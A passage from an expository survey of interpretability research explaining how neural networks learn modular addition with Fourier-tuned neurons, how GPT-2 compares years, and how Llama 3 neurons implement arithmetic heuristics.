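$$\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the Fourier coefficients of its weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer. Each term multiplies three coefficients, but the size limit applies to their squares. A frequency that takes up a fraction $q$ of the squared size therefore contributes at most in proportion to $q^{3/2}$. Putting everything into one frequency gives 1, an even split between two gives 0.71, and an even split among 56 gives 0.13.

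From this, Morwani and colleagues derive a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, the activation $x^2$ and at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. In every such network that reaches the maximum margin on the full addition table, each neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. For $p = 113$, the maximum margin is about 7.6 times that of the lookup table, even with the best scaling of the table's weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers, where the required width grows to $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$.

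The proof measures a network's total size by adding up the cubes of its neurons' sizes, while ordinary weight decay adds up the squares. To see how much this matters, Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71. With $x^2$ activations and the cubic penalty, the strongest frequency held almost all the power in each neuron's input weights. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, each neuron still favored one frequency, but that frequency held about 90% of the power.

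The prediction that every frequency appears holds less well outside the theorem's setting. For $p = 113$, the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five of the 56 frequencies, although it had more than the 448 neurons the theorem requires. Among other differences from the theorem's network, it used ReLU and attention and was trained on only part of the data. One likely cause is that all its neurons get their input from the same starting vectors for the numbers, so no neuron can use a frequency that those vectors lack.

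### How one wave outgrows the others

The margin argument describes the best possible network, which training might never reach. He et al. track how the weights change during training. Random starting weights contain every frequency, so each neuron begins as a mixture of waves. For one frequency in one neuron, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of the wave in the input and output weights, respectively. The misalignment $D$ is the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase.

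While all weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. The gradient for each frequency in each neuron then depends only on that frequency's own waves:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

Aligned waves grow fastest, and waves whose misalignment $D$ is more than 90 degrees shrink at first. Training also moves $D$ towards 0, which produces the doubled phases of the finished network. These changes follow gradient ascent on $\alpha^2\beta\cos D$, which again contains a product of three wave sizes. He et al. point out that lowering the loss at this stage amounts to raising the average margin.

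A small head start becomes decisive because growth speeds up with size. Take two aligned waves with $\alpha = \sqrt2\,\beta$, a ratio that the equations preserve. Then $d\beta/dt = 2p\beta^2$, and a wave that starts 20% smaller falls far behind:

| | At the start | When the larger wave has grown 10-fold | When it has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger wave | 1.00 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Smaller wave | 0.80 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
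| Ratio | 1.25 | 3.5 | 26 |

The table also suggests why the starting weights have to be small. The equations hold only while the logits are near zero. If a neuron starts close to its final size, the equations stop holding before one wave has outgrown the rest.

He and colleagues call this the lottery ticket mechanism because a frequency's starting size and misalignment determine whether it will dominate the neuron. They have proved only part of it. Their main theorems assume the activation $x^2$, small starting weights, training on every pair of inputs, and only one starting frequency in each neuron. Under these assumptions, the neuron keeps its frequency and its phases align. They also prove that when a neuron starts with many frequencies of equal size, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. The study's evidence for unequal starting sizes comes from simulations.

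### What weight decay removes

The theory does not include weight decay, so weight decay does not select the frequency. Weight decay matters when some pairs are missing from the training data, because the frequencies then no longer develop independently. He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the pairs for $p = 23$, with strong weight decay. By step 2,200, the network had memorized its training pairs, and single frequencies were already emerging in its neurons, along with noisy remnants of the others. It could answer an unseen pair only if it had seen the same two numbers in reverse order.

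After that, the dominant waves kept growing while weight decay removed the remnants, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay was the main force, and it slowly removed what was left of the remnants.

ReLU adds other frequencies to a neuron's weights even with complete data. Neurons that started with one frequency developed small waves at three and five times that frequency in their input weights, and at two and three times in their output weights. This doesn't fully match the transformers of Yip and colleagues, where the second wave in the pre-activation mostly had twice the main frequency. Weight decay may leave the extra waves in place because they help with difficult pairs.

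### Other groups

In June 2026 He and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite group. They proved that, with probability 1 for random starting weights, each neuron ends up with one irreducible representation or a complex conjugate pair. The proof again uses $x^2$ and the full table, holds the length of each weight list fixed, and replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small logits. If the logits are scaled small enough, the true and approximate training paths stay close for any fixed length of time, but the convergence happens in the limit of infinite time, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover training on the real loss.

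For groups in which the order of the elements doesn't matter, as in addition, a neuron ends up with the representation that dominates it at the start of training. Each representation is equally likely to be that one.

For other groups, a neuron's coefficients for one representation form a matrix, and the theorem shows that this matrix ends up with rank 1. A rank-1 matrix is the product of one column and one row, so for a four-dimensional representation, seven numbers determine all 16 entries. This fits the permutation networks of Wu and colleagues, where a neuron's response is the component of a vector along a fixed direction. But the theorem does not restrict those vectors to a small finite set, so it does not explain why the permutation neurons are constant on cosets.

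The margin argument also covers permutations of five objects, but it requires 1,190 neurons and predicts that the network uses every representation except the trivial one. The network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed had 128 neurons and used two representations.

### A single neuron that does not become tuned

"With probability 1" depends on the activation. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, considers one ReLU neuron that trains alone on the full addition table, without weight decay. The open question was whether such a neuron, if it fires for at least one pair at the start, always ends up with a single frequency. Memana shows that for every prime $p \geq 5$ it may not. (For $p = 3$ there is only one frequency, so the question doesn't arise.)

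The construction starts with a neuron that fires for only one pair. For $p = 5$, its input weights are 0.1 for $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and −1 for all other numbers. The pre-activation is then 0.2 for the pair (0, 0) and negative for the other 24 pairs. The output weight is −1 for the answer 0 and 0 for the other answers, so when the neuron fires, it lowers the logit of the right answer.

Training can reduce this harm by lowering the pre-activation $s$, which starts at 0.2, or by closing the gap $g$ between the output weights for wrong and right answers, which starts at 1. It does both at once, and throughout the process the quantity

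$$g^2 - \frac{p}{2(p-1)}\,s^2$$

stays constant. Here it is 0.975, so $g$ is still 0.987 when $s$ reaches 0. Memana proves that $s$ gets there in finite time. From then on the neuron fires for no input, its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

The frozen input weights are 0 for the number 0 and −1 for every other number. The output weights also take one value for the answer 0 and another for every other answer. Apart from a constant, each list of weights is a single spike, as in the lookup table, so each frequency accounts for $2/(p-1)$ of the squared size of the weights. For $p = 5$, each of the two frequencies accounts for half, and for $p = 113$, each of the 56 frequencies would account for 1.8%.

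Slightly different starting weights also leave the neuron in this example dead and untuned, so random Gaussian weights lead to this outcome with positive probability. This refutes the claim that tuning is certain, but the probability can be tiny. If only one pair is active, then at most one of the input weights for $a$ is nonnegative, or at most one of those for $b$ is. With $p = 113$ and random signs, the chance of this is below 1 in $10^{31}$.

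An appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol describes a neuron that stays active but does not become tuned. Again it fires only for 0 + 0 at the start, but now it raises the logit of the right answer, so training strengthens it. As its weights for $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ grow, pairs such as (0, 3) approach the point where the neuron would fire for them too. For those pairs it would promote the wrong answer 0, so training pushes their pre-activations back and they stay at exactly zero. The pre-activation for (0, 0) grows without limit, and the loss on that pair falls to zero, while the loss on every other pair remains $\ln p$, the value for guessing. The neuron has memorized one entry of the table, and its weights again approach an equal share of $2/(p-1)$ for each frequency.

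Neither case contradicts the theorems for $x^2$, because both depend on the range where ReLU is flat. Memana leaves open what happens with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is never exactly zero. The result does not cover weight decay or the Adam optimizer, which most of the networks in these studies used, and it does not apply to wide networks. One neuron cannot learn the whole table, so most of the loss remains, whereas in a wide network the other neurons change the gradient that each one receives.

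### Changing the learning rule

Wide networks can also learn different solutions to the same task, depending on how they are trained. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31. Their baseline was Adam with weight decay. In a second version, they rescaled the gradient of each first-layer neuron's input weights to the same length at every step, without changing its direction.

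Both versions learned to add with waves, and a sum of waves fitted to either network's logits gives the right answer for every test pair. But the networks divide the work differently:

| | Reference | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Effective number of neurons | 154 | 254 |
| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 67% | 88% |
| Accuracy with only the six strongest frequencies | 86% | 69% |
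| Accuracy without the six strongest frequencies | 19% | 46% |

The effective number is $(\sum_i a_i)^2 / \sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the size of neuron $i$'s output weights. It equals 256 if all neurons have output weights of the same size.

With equal gradients, the network depends on more of the 15 possible frequencies, but its individual neurons are more sharply tuned. Some of the increase in average tuning from 67% to 88% may come from neurons that the reference network hardly uses. About 84 of its 256 neurons have very small output weights, and the average includes them.

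Weight decay explains most of the difference in the number of neurons. In the reference network, neurons with weak gradients shrink because their gradients are too small to offset the decay. When Sager and colleagues reduced the decay on these neurons instead of changing their gradients, the computation spread just as widely across neurons. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, the computation stayed concentrated. The number of neurons a researcher finds in a circuit therefore depends partly on the optimizer.

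### What a tuned neuron is evidence of

A tuned neuron is good evidence that training favored one of the waves in its starting weights over the others. The equations for that wave's growth assume that the right answer is $a + b$, so the tuning also reflects the structure of the task. Tuning does not show that the task requires waves, since networks without tuned neurons can also add.

A neuron's tuning to a single frequency is weaker evidence about what the whole network can do. In the run trained on 75% of the pairs, single frequencies were emerging while the network still failed on pairs it had not seen in either order. An untuned neuron is just as ambiguous, because it may be dead, nearly unused or devoted to a memorized entry.

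## How GPT-2's neurons combine to prefer later years

Each network discussed so far learned one artificial task, and researchers could list all of that task's inputs. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned from ordinary text. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023) gave it prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and investigated why the model continues with a number above 32. The model has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons. "MLP 10" is the MLP layer of block 10.

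### What the model does

The prompts used 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 splits most years of earlier centuries into two tokens, so "1732" becomes "17" and "32". When a prompt ends in "17", the model only has to supply the last two digits. Hanna and colleagues left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 treats as a single token.

They measured performance by the probability difference

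$$\sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y$$

where $s$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the end year $y$. Over 10,000 prompts the average was 81.7%, and the model's first choice was always a valid year. The probabilities jump just after the start year and fall again 15 to 20 years later, probably because few wars or pilgrimages in the training text last longer.

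A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure. Hanna and colleagues therefore also recorded $p_{s+1} - p_{s-1}$, which measures whether the jump comes at the right place. GPT-2 averaged 6.0%, while the model that always answered 99 would score about 1%.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for every later layer at once. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) set out as a general method, limits the change to a chosen route through the network. To measure what MLP 10 sends directly to the logits, one proceeds as follows:

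1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save every layer's output.
2. Run it on the "01" prompt, which has 1701 in place of 1732, and save MLP 10's output.
3. Return to the normal run. In the final residual stream, replace MLP 10's output with the one from step 2, and compute the logits.

Block 11 still receives MLP 10's normal output, so any change in the logits comes from the direct route alone. A component that normally favors years after 32 will now favor years after 01, and the model will make more mistakes.

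### The circuit of layers

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. An MLP layer can't take input directly from earlier tokens, so attention heads have to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. By patching longer routes, such as from a head through MLP 8 to the logits, the researchers found a handful of heads in layers 5 to 9 that do this.

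To test the circuit, they fed the normal prompt only along its routes and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they put at 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they swapped the two prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%. It was negative because a model that behaves as if the war began in 1701 will favor the years soon after 1701, and most of those are too early for a war that began in 1732. The result therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the network prefers earlier years.

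### Reading a layer's output as scores over years

The logit lens interprets a component's output by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as in the neuron-logit map, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues plotted the scores for two-digit years as a heat map, with start years down the side and possible end years along the top.

The attention heads produce a diagonal line because they raise the score of the start year itself. MLPs 9 and 10 produce a triangle, since they raise the years after the start year, whatever it is. MLP 11 raises only about the first 50 years after it. MLP 8 has a diagonal but no triangle, and patching shows that it works mainly through the layers after it:

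| | Drop in performance from patching the direct route | Drop from patching routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

Later accounts sometimes omit these differences. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) labels all four layers "Greater-Than Computer" and describes each as directly boosting every later year. The paper uses the circuit as a reference answer for testing AI systems that do interpretability research.

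The logit lens leaves out the rescaling step before the unembedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gives implausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Hanna and colleagues checked their neuron plots with path patching, which includes the rescaling, and found the same patterns at different strengths.

### The neurons of MLP 10

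They examined MLP 10 closely because it contributes directly to the comparison. They patched the direct route of each of its 3,072 neurons separately and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the probability difference. For most neurons, the change was close to zero.

Patching neuron $i$ in this way adds

$$\big(h_i(01) - h_i(s)\big)\,v_i$$

to the final residual stream, where $h_i(s)$ is the neuron's activation for start year $s$ and $v_i$ its output weights. The ranking therefore picks out neurons whose activation changes when the start year becomes 01. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt would rank last, even if it strongly favored late years.

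In the heat map, neuron $i$ contributes $h_i(s)\,(u_y \cdot v_i)$ for start year $s$ and end year $y$, where $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. The start year only scales a fixed list of preferences, so a single neuron can't move the cutoff from 32 to 60 when the start year changes. The highest-ranked neurons do quite different things:

- The third-ranked neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50. For other start years it raises some end years and lowers others.
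- The fourth always raises later years, with little regard to the start year.
- The tenth lowers all years when the start year is among the last ten or so, where few valid answers remain. If it lowers them equally, it doesn't change their order and only moves probability from years to other words.

None of these neurons computes "greater than" by itself, but when Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the top ten, a rough triangle appeared. With the top 100 or 200, the triangle was much sharper, and the scores consistently rose from the start year to the next. Many of those 200 neurons, which make up 6.5% of the layer, presumably had almost no effect when patched alone, like the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

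An idealized example shows how such partial preferences can add up. Take four neurons with thresholds 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each fires when the start year is at or above its threshold, and lowers every end year up to the threshold by 1. Their total is:

| Start year | 00–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
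| 70 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The triangle appears, but it is coarse. For a start year of 50, the cutoff comes after 40, so the years 41 to 50 score as high as valid years. More thresholds make the triangle finer. A sharp step at each of the 97 start years from 02 to 98 requires at least 97 neurons, because none of the 97 lists of scores is a weighted sum of the others and each neuron supplies only one list. GPT-2's neurons are less orderly than these, but this minimum helps explain why ten neurons gave a blurred comparison and 100 gave a better one.

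Neurons combine more simply when a comparison has only two possible outcomes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a newer language model that compares two numbers in the prompt, and finds that its neurons jointly build a single direction in the residual stream that encodes the answer.

### What remained unexplained

Hanna and colleagues write that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" about how the MLP layers compute "greater than". Their neuron plots show that the neurons' contributions add up to a comparison, but not why each neuron fires for the start years it does.

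In the modular addition network, a formula in sines and cosines could replace most neurons' activations. No one had such a formula for the neurons of MLP 10, so their activations could not be fitted or replaced in this way. Also, only the output preferences in each heat map come from the weights. The activations come from running the model on prompts, and deriving them from the weights would require tracing the start year through the early MLP layers, the attention heads and MLPs 8 and 9.

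When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to MLP 8 in the two dimensions where it varies most, the start years lay in order along a curve, but removing those dimensions hardly changed performance. Removing all the information about the start year that a linear formula could extract from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. In the addition network, by contrast, removing the ten key directions made the model worse than guessing.

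The neuron plots therefore fit two explanations. The neurons might respond to the size of the number, or they might store memorized lists of which years follow which. Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2 somewhere between the two, and results on other prompts support this view. The same circuit handles prices, as in a necklace that costs from $1732 to $17-something, and recovers 88.9% of the model's performance there. It also activates when the correct answer is an earlier year. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year.

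### Later studies of the same neurons

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to give nearly the same output with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. The three features that varied most across the prompts each respond to start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow. Some of this evidence comes from the weights alone, because multiplying a feature's input weights by the tokens' starting vectors shows which years activate it. This is the closest anyone has come to explaining how the neurons combine, but it describes the transcoder's features rather than GPT-2's own neurons.

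Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by keeping only the top features or the top neurons and setting the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to reach the same level. The test may be somewhat unfair to the neurons because it ranked them by how much their activations vary, not by how much they affect the answer. Adding the 24th feature, which boosted all years about equally, made performance drop sharply.

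A different approach is to search for the smallest set of neurons that still does the job. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained a switch for every component of GPT-2. A neuron that is switched off gets its activation from a prompt with a different start year. They kept these neurons in the four late layers:

| | MLP 8 | MLP 9 | MLP 10 | MLP 11 |
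|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept, of 3,072 | 382 | 481 | 619 | 420 |

That is about 15% of the four layers. The circuit also includes neurons in MLPs 0 and 1, but none in MLPs 2 to 7. It got 99.2% of the prompts right by a lenient standard, which only required the model to give more probability to years more than ten after the start year than to years more than ten before it. Haider and colleagues introduced the ten-year gap so that a circuit could not succeed by always predicting a high number, but answering 99 every time would still pass for every start year up to 88. The circuit's predicted probabilities also stay close to those of the full model, which is better evidence than its accuracy.

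Removing neurons at random is far more harmful. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), accuracy on the task fell to 33.8% when 30% of the neurons were removed and to zero when half were. The two results are compatible, since random removal also takes out neurons that the task needs, and it deletes activations, whereas Haider and colleagues replaced them with realistic ones.

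Neither study covers what the neurons do in other text. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the output weights of GPT-2's MLP layers into 9,208 units and ranks them by importance for the year task. In ordinary text, the top unit in MLP 8 responds to passages about quantities, such as "not normally deeper than", so parts of the circuit may be used for comparisons in general.

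*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, found much narrower units. The company trained transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, and drew the same heat maps for these features. One feature is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. Another responds only to the start year 11. Others promote even numbers or multiples of 5, which resembles the simple rules researchers have found in the arithmetic neurons of Llama models.

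These narrow features are weak evidence that GPT-2 memorized its answers, even though they look like entries in a lookup table. Goodfire selected them using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, which favors features specific to that year. Transcoder training also rewards features that are rarely active, so it may split one broad preference into several narrow ones.

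## The arithmetic neurons of Llama 3 read as a collection of simple rules

Hanna and colleagues could not explain why individual GPT-2 neurons respond to particular start years. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such explanations in larger models doing ordinary arithmetic. They gave most of the important neurons a short description, such as "fires when the result is between 150 and 180". They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than a general algorithm for arithmetic.

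The main example is Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. It has a token for every whole number below 1,000, so a prompt such as "226 - 68 =" has four tokens, and the model must produce the answer, 158, in one step. When both numbers are between 0 and 300, it gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions (with the remainder dropped).

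### From whole layers to 200 neurons in each

Nikankin and colleagues began with attention heads and whole MLP layers, using 100 correctly answered prompts for each operation. They patched one component at a time, taking its activation from a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". For these two prompts, with the answers 158 and 38, the component's effect is

$$E = \frac12\left(\frac{q_{38} - p_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158} - q_{158}}{q_{158}}\right)$$

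where $p$ is the probability of an answer before patching and $q$ is its probability afterwards. Suppose patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and cuts that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The first MLP layer also matters. Some of its neurons respond to a property of a single number, such as ending in 8 or being greater than 100, and add this information for later layers to use.

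To check that these components are enough, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over all arithmetic prompts. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit, a ratio they call NL, and computed

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $c$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is a model in which every component has its average activation. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as $M$ and 0 if it does no better than $\emptyset$. The arithmetic circuit scored 0.96 on average and scored lowest on multiplication, at 0.90.

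Faithfulness is different from accuracy, although Nikankin and colleagues take this result to mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. If the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20, its ratio is 0.95. If the averages alone give a ratio of 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is $(0.95 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.9$, even though it gives the wrong answer.

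They located the answer with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal vector at one layer and position and try to pick the right answer out of 1,000 numbers. The probes were accurate only at the last position, from layer 16 on. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* puts the point slightly later, at layer 19, the first layer where a probe got more than half of the answers right, whether the problem was written as an equation, a word problem or Python code.

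Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons of layers 16 to 31 one at a time and found that few had much effect. For each operation, keeping the 200 most important neurons in each layer (roughly 1.5%, or 3,200 neurons in all) and replacing the others with their averages was enough for high faithfulness.

They write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, but this is probably too high. The figure appears to come from comparing two operations at a time. On average, the neurons important for both made up 54% of those important for either. With 3,200 important neurons per operation, two operations therefore share about 2,240, or 70% of each set. So at most about 30% of an operation's important neurons can be missing from all three other sets.

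### Neurons as stored pairs of pattern and answer

To interpret these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues used an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). That paper points out that an MLP layer has almost the same formula as an older kind of network with a built-in memory. The memory compares the input with a list of keys and returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match. The only difference is that the memory scales its weights to add up to 1. The paper conjectures that a neuron's key matches a pattern in the text and its value promotes the tokens likely to come next.

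For arithmetic, the pattern would be a property of the numbers in the prompt, and the tokens would be plausible answers. These are some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list, with the numbers each one promotes most and some of its labels:

| Layer and neuron | Operation | Numbers promoted most | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 9208 | Addition | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 | Result from 240 to 270 |
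| 30, 9988 | Multiplication | 585, 936, 546, 637, 975 | Result or an operand is a multiple of 13 |
| 29, 1647 | Subtraction | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 | Result is a multiple of 8 |
| 16, 10226 | Addition | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 | First operand from 0 to 50 |

The top three neurons are what Nikankin and colleagues call direct heuristics, which fire for certain results and promote those same results. The layer 16 neuron is an indirect heuristic. It responds to the size of an operand but promotes numbers with no visible connection to that size. The researchers suggest that such neurons often write information for later layers to use.

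In the running example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is a direct heuristic. It fires strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. It therefore helps 158, but it helps 157 and 168 too. Other neurons have to separate these candidates. An idealized version with three rules, each adding 1 to every answer that fits, looks like this:

| Answer | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
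|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit of result is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No rule identifies 158 by itself, but together they put it first.

### Labelling thousands of neurons automatically

Nikankin and colleagues looked through many activation grids and defined five types of rule:

- **Range:** a number lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
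- **Modulo:** a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- **Pattern:** a number has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- **Identical operands:** both numbers in the prompt are the same.
- **Multi-result:** the result of a division belongs to a small set, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

The range, modulo and pattern types can apply to an operand or to the result. A program then compares each neuron with each rule:

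1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300, which gives a grid.
2. For a direct heuristic, use the logit lens on the neuron's output weights to find how much they promote each number.
3. Make a second grid that contains, for each pair of operands, the logit of the correct answer to that problem.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell. The product shows how much the neuron helps the right answer on each prompt. For an indirect heuristic, skip steps 2 to 4 and use the activations alone.
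5. List all the prompts that fit the rule and count them. Call this number $k$.
6. List the $k$ prompts with the highest values in the neuron's grid.
7. Divide the number of prompts on both lists by $k$. If the overlap reaches 0.6, the neuron gets the rule as a label.

Of the 45,451 subtraction prompts with results of zero or more, 4,216 fit the rule "result from 150 to 180". Neuron 12439 gets the label for this rule if at least 2,530 (60%) of its top 4,216 prompts fit it. A neuron unrelated to the rule would have an overlap of about 9%, so 60% is strong evidence of a connection.

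The same threshold is much weaker for broad rules. About half of all additions have an even result, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with the rule "result is even" by about 50%. A slight preference for even results could raise this to 60%. Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule. The modulo type alone contains 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so they chose the threshold by manually estimating how many false matches and misses it produced.

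With this method, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one label. The researchers found no recognizable pattern in the rest. They don't report how many unimportant neurons also get labels, which would be helpful to know.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* offers a partial check by applying the same method and threshold to neurons that are important for equations, word problems and Python code alike. In Llama-3-8B, the method labelled all of the multiplication neurons and 95% of the subtraction neurons, but only 76% of the addition neurons and 55% of the division neurons. Averaged over the operations, only 31% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. Shuffling the labels among neurons reduced this to 1% to 5%, so the labels capture something about each neuron.

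The agreement is less impressive on a less strict measure, the overlap between the kinds of rule a neuron had in two formats. For multiplication, this overlap averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was still 0.57 after shuffling because many multiplication neurons share the same common labels.

### What breaks when the labelled neurons are gone

To check whether the model depends on the labelled neurons, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons with a given label to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had answered correctly beforehand. For example, "226 - 68 =" fits the rule "first operand is even". The same neurons were removed for both sets of prompts, so the number removed can't explain any difference between the sets.

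For most rules, accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that did not. On the prompts that fit, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The researchers say it did not fall further because some neurons fail to fire on some of the prompts that fit their rule, and because each prompt fits several rules, so the others partly make up for the missing one.

They then chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. They used the operands and the correct answer to work out which rules the prompt fit, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. The same happened in Llama3-70B and in two older models with six to seven billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

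This is good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for a particular prompt, but weaker evidence of how the model calculates. The researchers used the right answer to choose the neurons, and many of them promote that answer, so removing them would make the model less accurate regardless of what made them fire. The tests of the coset account had a similar weakness, since networks that could not have been using cosets also passed them.

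Patching these neurons can also correct mistakes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes problems that Llama-3-8B solved as Python code or word problems but got wrong as plain equations. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications, while copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The neurons evidently have the same function in all three formats, but part of that function is to carry the finished answer to the output, so the patch may simply copy the right answer into the failed run.

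### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

If the model works by combining rules, it might fail on a prompt because too few rules apply or because the rules that apply are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the problem, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower.

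This explanation is fairly shallow. A model answers wrongly when another answer's logit is higher than the right answer's, so one would expect the neurons to have contributed less to the right answer. The result doesn't explain why they contribute less on those particular prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the model's errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a network can implement an algorithm imprecisely and so make occasional mistakes.

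To find out whether the rules had replaced some earlier method, the researchers studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of labelled neurons formed gradually. In each intermediate copy, neurons that kept their rules until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the labelled neurons' total contribution. At every stage, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random important neurons lowered it far less.

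So the neurons mattered throughout the period studied, with no sign of a sudden switch like the one in grokking. But Pythia-6.9B is a poor stand-in for Llama3-8B. Even at the end of training, it got only 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions right. It got 75% of divisions right, but half of those have the answer 0. A model that hasn't learned to add well may have only scattered rules, and we could infer little from them about a model that adds correctly 97% of the time.

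### Whether the model has an algorithm after all

Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models do arithmetic using something between memorization and a robust algorithm. The individual rules are well supported, but it is harder to defend the claim that the model has no algorithm just because each neuron follows a simple rule.

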